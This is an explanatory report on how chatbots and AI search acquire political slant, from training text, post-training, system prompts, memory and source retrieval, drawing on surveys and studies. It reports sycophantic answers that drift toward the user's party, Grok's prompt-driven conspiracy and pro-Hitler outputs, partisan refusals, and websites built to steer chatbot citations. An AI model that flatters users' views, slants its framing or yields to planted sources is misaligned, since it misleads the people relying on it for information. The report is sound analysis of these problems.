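# Chatbots and AI search as apparently neutral sources: how opinions, bias and agreement with the user get into answers

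## How a chatbot or AI search tool produces an answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in text it generates itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used in the United States, followed by Google's Gemini. Some of these programs first look up web pages and write their answers from them, usually with citations. This is called AI search, and it includes the short summaries Google now shows above its ordinary results. The term "conversational system" covers both chatbots and AI search tools.

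People use chatbots for more than looking up simple facts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. Roughly four in ten adults used them to search for information, one in five for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support.

The user gets a single fluent reply, but several separate steps shape it, and any of them can change its content. This section follows the question "Should rents be capped?" through those steps because people disagree about it and the answer depends on both facts and values.

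### From training text to reply

Every conversational system is built on a large language model. The developer first trains this model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, which includes economics textbooks, tenants' leaflets, landlords' newsletters and many newspaper columns about rent control. The model becomes more likely to produce arguments that appear often in that text. At this stage it does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about rents, it may continue with four more exam questions.

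The company then trains the text predictor to answer people, a stage called post-training. It shows the model examples of good answers. It also asks people to compare answers and mark the one they prefer, and uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training heavily influences whether the reply about rents opens with "most economists doubt it" or with "there are arguments on both sides". It also heavily influences the model's tendency to agree with the user, since reward models can favor agreement.

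The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that the company puts in the model's input before every conversation, and users normally do not see it. If it includes a line against giving opinions on contested political questions, the model might answer a question about rent caps with a list of arguments instead of a verdict. The company can add or delete that line without retraining the model. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia voter named Adam Johnson recalls that ChatGPT once refused to discuss politics with him. In September 2026 it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A new model, a new system prompt or his own phrasing could explain the change, and he had no way to find out which.

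AI search adds retrieval, the step that finds and selects pages to answer from. Software turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches pages and places passages from them in the model's input before the model writes its answer. If the passages for a question about rents come from a property owners' association and two newspapers that quote it, the answer will probably reflect the association's view.

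Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations, so someone who once asked for help against an eviction may later get an answer on rent caps that begins with security for tenants. Adapting answers to stored or inferred information about the user is called personalization. Switching memory off does not remove all of it. Models often still have access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

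The wording of the question also affects the answer. A user who asks "Why do rent caps fail?" assumes that they fail, and one who asks "How would a rent cap protect families?" assumes that it would, while "Should rents be capped?" leaves both points open. The input includes everything else the user has typed in the conversation, too. Johnson, for example, told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. The answer depends partly on chance, because the model normally picks each word from several likely ones, so the same question asked twice yields two somewhat different answers.

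Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers. Researchers therefore rely largely on audits, systematic tests that send many questions to a system and score the answers. But many audits query the model through a programming interface, and the Center for Information Technology Policy warns that this leaves out the instructions, tools and personalization of the consumer version.

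### One answer in place of ten links

A traditional search engine would respond to the question about rents with a page of ten links. It might list a tenants' union, a landlords' association, a university study, an encyclopedia and several newspapers. The reader sees the names, can tell that some are rivals, and chooses among them.

The search engine decides the order of the links on that page, and readers tend to seek out information that agrees with what they already believe, which is called selective exposure. An engine that personalizes results might also produce a filter bubble, a view of the world that an algorithm has narrowed for one person. The term "echo chamber" is broader and covers any setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, whether through their own choice or a system's. Still, a page of links lets readers see where sources disagree.

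A chatbot or AI search tool selects and weighs information before the reader sees the answer. Citations could make up for this if people followed them. For its study *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India and watched them work on a shared screen. Most took the presence of citations as proof of accuracy, and few checked them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Some assumed that an answer with links to several viewpoints must be neutral and true. Only one interviewee asked how much each source had contributed, and whether the mix might be 70% Fox News. CNTI chose interviewees for variety among people who use chatbots at least weekly, so the study cannot show how common these habits are.

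### Slant and agreement with the user

A single answer can have two different faults, slant and sycophancy. Slant is a leaning toward one side of a disputed question, whoever is asking. For example, a tenant and a landlord would both get a reply that favors rent caps. Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming the user more than the facts or fair judgment warrant, so the tenant would read that caps work and the landlord would read that they backfire.

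The training text, post-training and system prompt are largely the same for all users of a product, so a leaning that comes from them will tend to appear in everyone's answers. Memory and the wording of questions differ from person to person. These shared and individual influences are not fully separate, because post-training also sets how strongly a model responds to hints about the user's views, and the pages retrieved depend on the words of the query.

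An audit that measures a chatbot's overall slant can miss its tendency to agree with users. If a chatbot leans left for left-wing users and right for right-wing users by the same amount, a test that averages over both groups would show no slant. A test that gives the chatbot no information about the user might also miss the problem.

The Center for Information Technology Policy tried to get around this by testing people's own accounts. In the days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Software sent the same election questions through each account twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side), with no information about whether memory had been on. Switching memory on moved answers toward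 the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a tenth of the typical spread in the ratings. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary. Some of the shift may also not be sycophancy, because personalization is often useful. For example, a tenant in Oregon who asks about rent caps is better off with an answer about Oregon's law.

The form of the shift is more interesting than its size. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources used either, and the slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasized. This is framing: the choice of which true facts to stress, in what order and in what words. It can carry a slant that is the same for everyone just as well as one that follows the user. Here are two invented answers to the question about rents:

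> Rent caps protect people who already have a home. Tenants in capped apartments pay less and tend to stay longer, which lets them put down roots. Landlords object that caps cut into their income, and some sell their buildings.

> Rent caps can shrink the supply of homes to rent. Some landlords sell their buildings, and people who are still looking have fewer apartments to choose from. Tenants who already have a capped apartment pay less and tend to stay longer.

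If every sentence in both answers is true of some city, a fact-checker would pass them both. They share most of their facts, including the lower rents, the longer stays and the landlords who sell. But the first opens with the people who gain and mentions the sales only as part of a complaint from an interested party, while the second opens with the people who lose and presents the same sales as a plain fact about supply. Only one answer mentions the roots, and only one mentions the people still looking. A reader who sees only one answer has no particular reason to suspect that anything is missing.

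### Three meanings of "neutral"

OpenAI says on its election page, which NPR quotes, that it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral", a phrase that can mean at least three things.

A chatbot or AI search tool can be neutral in three senses. It can treat each side equally, giving each similar space, a similar tone and its best arguments. It can match public opinion, so that the views in its answers are spread roughly as they are in the population. Or it can follow the evidence, giving each claim the weight that the research supports, however many people or parties believe it.

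On many questions, following the evidence, treating both sides equally and matching public opinion lead to similar answers. On whether genetically modified foods are safe to eat, they lead to three different answers, each neutral by one standard and biased by the other two. Large scientific reviews have found no greater risk in eating the approved foods than in eating their conventional counterparts, yet in many countries more people call such foods unsafe than safe. An answer that followed the evidence would say that the approved foods are as safe as others. One that treated both sides equally would give half its space to the case that the foods are dangerous, and one that matched public opinion in those countries would give that case more than half.

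Applying any of these standards also takes judgment. To treat all sides equally, somebody has to decide which sides to include, such as whether "abolish private landlords" is one of them in a debate about rents. To reflect public opinion, somebody has to choose whose opinions to count, and a sample of city tenants will not match the country as a whole. Evidence can show how a cap affects rents and building, but it only partly answers "Should rents be capped?" because it cannot settle how much a sitting tenant's security should count against a newcomer's search for a home. A company that calls its chatbot neutral and a critic who calls it biased may both be right, by different standards.

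### How many people use chatbots for news and elections

Chatbots are a minor but growing source of news in the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Only 1% named them as their preferred way of getting news. AI summaries in search results reach far more people. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults came across them at least sometimes in the same month, and that 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may be noticing them more. The polling center AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% of adults, and use of AI search results from 7%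 to 15%.

For elections the estimates are much further apart. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share of adults doing so at 8%, based on a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026. Of the adults who did, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, also in 2026, put the share at 40% of adults. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites both numbers and attributes the gap to how the pollsters ask. It does not give the wording behind the higher figure, so the exact cause can only be inferred, but other surveys show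 how much wording can change a result.

Much of the difference is probably due to how broad the questions were. The 8% are people who said, within a single week, that they were using chatbots for information about one particular set of elections. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports on a much broader question, whether people use chatbots to get information about politics. About 56% of adults said never, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally, which is close to the figure from NCoC and the Carter Center.

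The answer options also affect the results. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever used the tools to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August, Haner reports, respondents had a scale from "often" to "never", and 35% chose something other than "never". Growth over six months cannot explain much of that difference, since 25% had already chosen something other than "never" on the same scale in 2025. Apparently, many people who occasionally get news from a chatbot will choose "rarely" if the survey offers it and otherwise answer no.

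Percentages also depend on the group they describe. The 8% of adults in the October survey are 15% of chatbot users. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% is instead the share of voters who planned to seek political information from chatbots. NPR mistakenly wrote that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but 42% is the share of all adults, and the share of chatbot users is 86%.

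The 8% figure is the better estimate of how many people deliberately asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections, because the survey question was so specific. Even 40% may be too low an estimate of how many people saw AI-written text about politics that year. Someone who types a candidate's name into Google and reads the summary at the top has received a generated answer, but may well tell a pollster that they never use a chatbot.

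## How training and company instructions give a chatbot opinions

Researchers say a chatbot has "opinions" when, across many questions on one issue, worded in many ways, it writes in favor of one side more often than the other. This pattern can arise without anyone at the company intending it. It can start in the text the model first learns from, and both post-training and the system prompt can strengthen or reverse it.

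### Training text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political text gives a model a political leaning by training RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that were already old at the time, on more of it. They used six collections of text of similar size, three from news sites and three from the discussion forum Reddit. Each source had one collection that leaned left, one that leaned right and one that did neither. They trained a separate copy of each model further on each collection, then tested it on the 62 statements of the political compass, an online quiz that gives people a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing answers, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and checked whether it favored words like "agree" or "disagree".

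Training on extra political text generally moved the models in the direction the text leaned, left or right. In the clearest case, left-leaning Reddit discussions moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (somewhat conservative) to −3.03 (somewhat liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Copies of the same model differed only in the extra text, so the text caused the shifts. But the experiment could not show which way the training text of real chatbots leans.

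Later work filled that gap for three models whose developers publish their training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew large random samples of the training text and used AI classifiers to sort the documents. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training had a clear political leaning. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing came up more in the left-leaning documents, and taxes, markets, gun laws and Christianity more in the right-leaning ones.

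The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting guides. They compared the models' positions on eight issues with the positions in the training text and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only eight issues and the different collections of training text agreed with each other at 0.96. A model's positions would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation does not prove that changing the data would change the model. The case for training text as a cause therefore still relies on the older experiment with RoBERTa and GPT-2.

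### Post-training

In 2023 many researchers thought that post-training pushed models to the left, largely because of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the spread of each model's answers with that of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had been through only the first stage of training came closest to people with moderate politics and low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

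The makeup of the workforce that rated answers for one of OpenAI's earlier models may explain the shift. Most of these workers were young and had a college degree, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warned against reading too much into the match between the workers and the models' opinions, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial products. Post-training also does not always cause the shift, since AI21's post-trained model still resembled the models without post-training.

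OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-003 matched the opinions of both liberals and very conservative people less closely than davinci, a model without post-training, and the drop was much larger for very conservative people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. One reason is that text-davinci-003 gave nearly all the probability to a single option on most questions. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates liberal opinion and doesn't reflect its range.

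These models have long been out of use. OLMo 3 is one of the few current models whose whole training process can be studied, because its developer also publishes the post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found that this data contained less political text than the data from the first stage, but that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one among the example answers and by more than four to one in the comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. The model leaned the same way on the issues before and after post-training. At least in this case, post-training seems to have reinforced an existing leaning.

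Training may give a model a political lean even if human raters' politics play no part. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the reward models used in post-training learn to reward only truth. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, covering science, common knowledge and facts from Wikipedia. The resulting reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

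Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the leaning. The first was political content in the datasets, but this was rare (about 2% in one and under 1% in the others), and the leaning remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more uses of "not". To test this, they trained a very simple program that registers only short sequences of words. It reproduced the leaning on one of the four datasets, so style does not explain most of it.

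They left the question open. Ceron and colleagues have since found that The Pile, the text Pythia was trained on, had the most lopsided political content of the four first-stage collections they examined. The reward models' leaning may have come from there. But Pythia's positions also matched its training text less closely than any other model's did, which counts against this explanation.

### Differences between companies and countries

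Chatbots resemble each other to a degree, as expected if their developers all draw on similar web text, but *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also found clear differences. Because few people give a chatbot a political quiz, the researchers instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. Each model then received its own description in a new conversation and judged how positive or negative the writer seemed about the person.

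American models working in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favorable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini described people associated with equality and the environment relatively favorably, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so for people associated with national sovereignty. These models date from 2024, before the changes to Grok described below. The same model's descriptions also varied with the language of the question.

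Buyl and colleagues' title is slightly stronger than their study can support. They did not try to identify causes, and because each model graded its own text, some of the differences may come from the grading. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which national differences appear. They tested seven small models, four Chinese and three Western, before and after post-training. They gave each model short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft strays over a border and the other side shoots it down, and had it choose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles to cancel out effects of the plot.

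Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would guess from the maker's country. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The other cases are much weaker, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight.

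This seems to conflict with the result for OLMo 3, which leaned left before any post-training. Both results may be right, since one concerns countries in conflict and the other domestic policy. Another possibility, which Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule out, is that the models had leanings before post-training that a forced choice between A and B did not reveal.

### Grok and its changing instructions

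The system prompt is the easiest stage to observe because a company can change it overnight and users see the results the next morning. This happened several times in 2025 with Grok, which answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to avoid sources that named Musk or President Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

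On May 14 somebody changed the prompt again, and for a few hours Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, described an unauthorized change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company admitted that its review of prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and promised more checks. xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist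 responses* (2025).

xAI could not blame a rogue employee for what followed in the summer. Musk was complaining publicly about Grok's answers and promising to fix them. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his, as WBUR (2025) reported. In early July the system prompt gained an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, and another to give "politically incorrect" answers. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

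xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on July 8 and restored it a week later. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by the episode. He pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that a language model does not precisely understand its system prompt and is still predicting the next word. Much of the writing online that advertises itself as politically incorrect is presumably racist, so an instruction to write that way can bring the racism along.

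The New York Times tested how these changes affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI probably did not want this shift to the left. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

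The test has only 41 questions and covers one unusually interventionist company, but it separates the effects of instructions from those of training better than most academic studies do. A few sentences in a system prompt were enough to change a chatbot's political answers to many questions within days, though the company had poor control over the direction of the change.

### How an opinion shows in the text

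Some chatbots openly take sides. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models in the run-up to Sweden's 2026 election by having them write about 107 neutrally worded political issues. On 50 of the issues, at least half of Grok's texts argued only in favor of the proposal, and the same was true of DeepSeek on 38. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 issues. No model argued mostly against any proposal. This may reflect the choice and wording of the proposals as much as the models themselves, because asking a model to write about "free dental care" nudges it toward writing in favor of it.

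More often, the opinion lies in the choice of facts. The Times asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the system prompt of mid-May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of July 6, it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents. In an earlier reply on X, the one that had angered Musk, it said that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which The Decoder notes several studies support. Depending on whether it counts incidents or deaths, a chatbot could in principle give accurate figures and still leave readers with opposite impressions of which side is more dangerous.

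Framing, which the two answers about rent caps illustrated, also affects texts with no politics in them. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego found that chatbots' summaries of product reviews put a more positive framing on the products than the reviews themselves did, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

Single words can carry a judgment too. On July 8, 2025, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called the same idea "subjective fluff". Usually the wording is less blatant. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, Claude's description of Edward Snowden, the contractor who made secret American surveillance programs public, uses the phrase "leaking classified information" and then the word "revelations". "Leaking" suggests a breach of duty, while "revelations" suggests a service to the public.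 Claude itself rated the description "neutral", and the two words may well have balanced each other out.

A refusal can also be partisan, even though it contains no argument. Suppose a chatbot writes a speech for rent caps on request, but answers a request for a speech against them with a paragraph about the complexity of housing policy. Each user sees only one reply, and neither looks biased unless compared with the other. Santurkar and colleagues make the broader point that any response to a question of opinion conveys a view, including a refusal.

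### A preference for what already exists

Most of this research places chatbots on a left-right scale, which can miss other leanings. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found a leaning toward the status quo in a peer-reviewed study of chatbot advice on climate questions, which ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes in detail. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

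The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They gave each version to six chatbots twice, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers. The chatbots favored going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so all six seem to share the tendency. However, advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of it.

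Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a policy can do harm and the fact that someone adopted it is weak evidence that it works. But the scenarios mentioned neither reason, and a gap of 36 percentage points is hard to justify with them. If the habit carries over to housing, people would tend to read that their city should keep its rent cap if it has one and not introduce one if it doesn't. Tests of left-right bias could easily miss this, because the opposite answers would cancel out in the average.

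In moral dilemmas, language models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "yes" would give the same advice. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had language models vote on real Swiss referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A no vote in a referendum usually keeps the law as it is, so it is hard to tell whether the models tend to reject change or just to avoid the word "yes".

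### Why so many tests find a lean to the left

Many tests place chatbots left of center, though how far left depends heavily on the test. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with American voters, legislators and judges, and found that a model's mild overall position is often an average of strong views in both directions. The same model can be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Explanations of chatbots' opinions therefore have to account for these strong views as well as the average.

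Training text is the best-supported explanation for the general direction in which chatbots lean. An experiment and a count of documents both support it, and it would explain why models from competing companies lean the same way, since they train on text from much the same web. The main evidence against it is that, in the study by Santurkar and colleagues, the models without post-training gave answers closest to those of moderates. However, such models answer survey questions erratically, and erratic answers can look moderate.

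The evidence that raters' politics contribute to chatbots' left lean is weaker. It is mostly a resemblance between one company's models and one group of workers. The reward models trained only on true and false statements leaned left without any raters' preferences, so the lean does not depend on raters, though they may well add to it.

xAI showed that a company can deliberately change its chatbot's answers. Deliberate policy is a poor explanation for the lean that chatbots share, though, because xAI's owner wanted the opposite, and Grok without its special instructions still answered much like its rivals. An unintended effect of company policy is more plausible. If every company trains its chatbot to avoid insulting minorities, the chatbots could become liberal on social questions in particular without anyone intending it. This would fit the finding by Aldahoul and colleagues that, compared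 with members of Congress, most models were moderate on ordinary party politics but very liberal on civil rights.

Finally, some of the lean comes from accuracy. In the United States, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to accept that human activity is warming the climate, so a chatbot that reports the science correctly will score as left-leaning on that question. Correcting this "bias" makes the answer less accurate. In 2025 Grok began to give weight to fringe arguments against climate science, which the climate researcher Andrew Dessler recognized as old denialist talking points, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*.

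But accuracy cannot fully explain the left lean. If it did, the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements should have leaned left most strongly on climate change. Their lean there was modest. They leaned left most strongly on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and they leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Many of the tests also use statements about free childcare or the level of immigration, which have no factually correct answer. A consistent lean on questions like these has to come from the text, the training or the instructions. Outsiders cannot measure how much each contributes to ChatGPT or Gemini as long as the companies keep their training data private.

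## How the choice of sources tilts an AI search answer

The web pages an AI search tool draws on can slant its answer even if the model has no leaning on the question. Outsiders can study these pages more easily than training data, because the tool usually cites them. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) describe how such a tool produces an answer in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. The model writes several search queries, a search engine ranks pages for each, and the tool keeps the top few, summarizes them and answers from the summaries. It then attaches citations, although some sentences get none.

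### Writing the queries

An AI search tool asked "Should rents be capped?" could reasonably search for "rent control housing supply", which will probably bring up economists and landlords' groups, or "rent control eviction rates", which will bring up more tenants' groups. The user may never learn which search the tool ran. The user's own wording can narrow the results in the same way.

Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about 13 political parties in the United States and Japan from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search. When the answers cited few primary sources, the search results behind them also contained few. This suggests that the sources depend more on the search step, including the queries the model writes, than on the model's later choice among the results.

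The researchers also gave the tools profiles of users with different political views and levels of knowledge, and the kinds of sites cited changed little. Any slant from the choice of sources may therefore be similar for all users. But the researchers sorted sites by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there, not by politics, so the tools could still have cited different outlets of the same kind to a conservative and a progressive.

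### Ranking the pages

AI search tools often favor the same sites as traditional search engines. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. When an AI tool and a traditional engine returned the same site for a query, that site was most often the traditional engine's top result.

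Any tilt in the ranking can therefore carry over into the answer. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examines whether search results have such a tilt. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, the researchers used bots to enter neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" into four search engines. They counted the parties and politicians named in the headlines and web addresses of the results. In Europe, the radical right's share of these mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. In the United States, 83% of the election issues in Google's results were ones that matter more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, the figure was 62%. The other engines' results were more balanced.

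These figures measure attention rather than approval, because Damião and colleagues did not score the tone of the results, and many of the mentions may come from critical articles. They also collected 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Only Copilot had access to the web. In the US test, its answers stressed much the same issues as the results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This is consistent with a chatbot taking on the emphasis of its search engine, but the sample is small and two years old.

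Contracts also determine which pages a tool can use. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none, although the BBC is Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. In the same test, about half of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC. IPPR, which wants AI companies to pay for news, attributes the gap partly to licensing. The Guardian has agreements with AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block the companies' access. The Guardian is left of center and the Telegraph is conservative, so ChatGPT's sources would be rated left-leaning in this test even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

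People can also write pages for chatbots to find. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. In those tests, Copilot cited the site in 75% of its answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

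Democrats have benefited from similar sites. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district "care about affordability", the answer opened with the Democrat Sean McCann's "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The site belongs to a group of 37 whose operators NPR could not identify. Few other pages probably compared affordability plans in that district, so a page written to match the question probably had little competition. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so filtering them out seems possible.

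### Keeping a few

The AI tools that Zhang and colleagues tested cited pages from an average of 3.4 sites per answer, compared with 7.3 on a first page of Google or Bing results. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers. Over the whole set of queries, though, the AI tools spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites than the search engines did, and 37% of all the sites in the study appeared only in AI answers. AI search can therefore draw on a wide range of sites in total while each reader sees very few of them, which gives a single partisan page more influence on the answer.

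Zhang and colleagues measured political leaning with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The sources of all six AI tools leaned left on average, but so did those of Google and Bing. Gemini stood out because 6.4% of its rated citations were to far-left sites. Grok had the fewest "neutral" answers, at 16%, but the researchers counted an answer as neutral only if its sources averaged exactly zero. An answer that cites both a far-left and a far-right site can therefore count as neutral, while one whose only source is a slightly left-leaning newspaper counts as biased.

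In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found a liberal lean. They asked models with web search to check political claims, and scored the cited sites by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. The lean in both studies may have little to do with AI. Damião and colleagues point out that many widely trusted American news outlets are rated left-leaning, so a tool that simply cites trusted outlets more often will score as left-leaning.

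### Summarizing them

Suppose the tool has found three pages in favor of rent caps and three against. The answer can still lean if most of its statements come from one side's pages. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly AI search uses its sources in *Answer Bubbles*, though they did not measure political skew. They took 11,000 real questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and put them to five systems:

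- GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, without web search
- the same model with web search
- Google's AI Overviews
- Perplexity's search tool, running on a Grok model
- ordinary Google search

The systems drew on different parts of the web. The 100 sites that GPT-4o-mini cited most had a 25% overlap with the 100 that appeared most in ordinary Google results, compared with 68% for AI Overviews. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary Google results. GPT-4o-mini relied more on encyclopedias and news.

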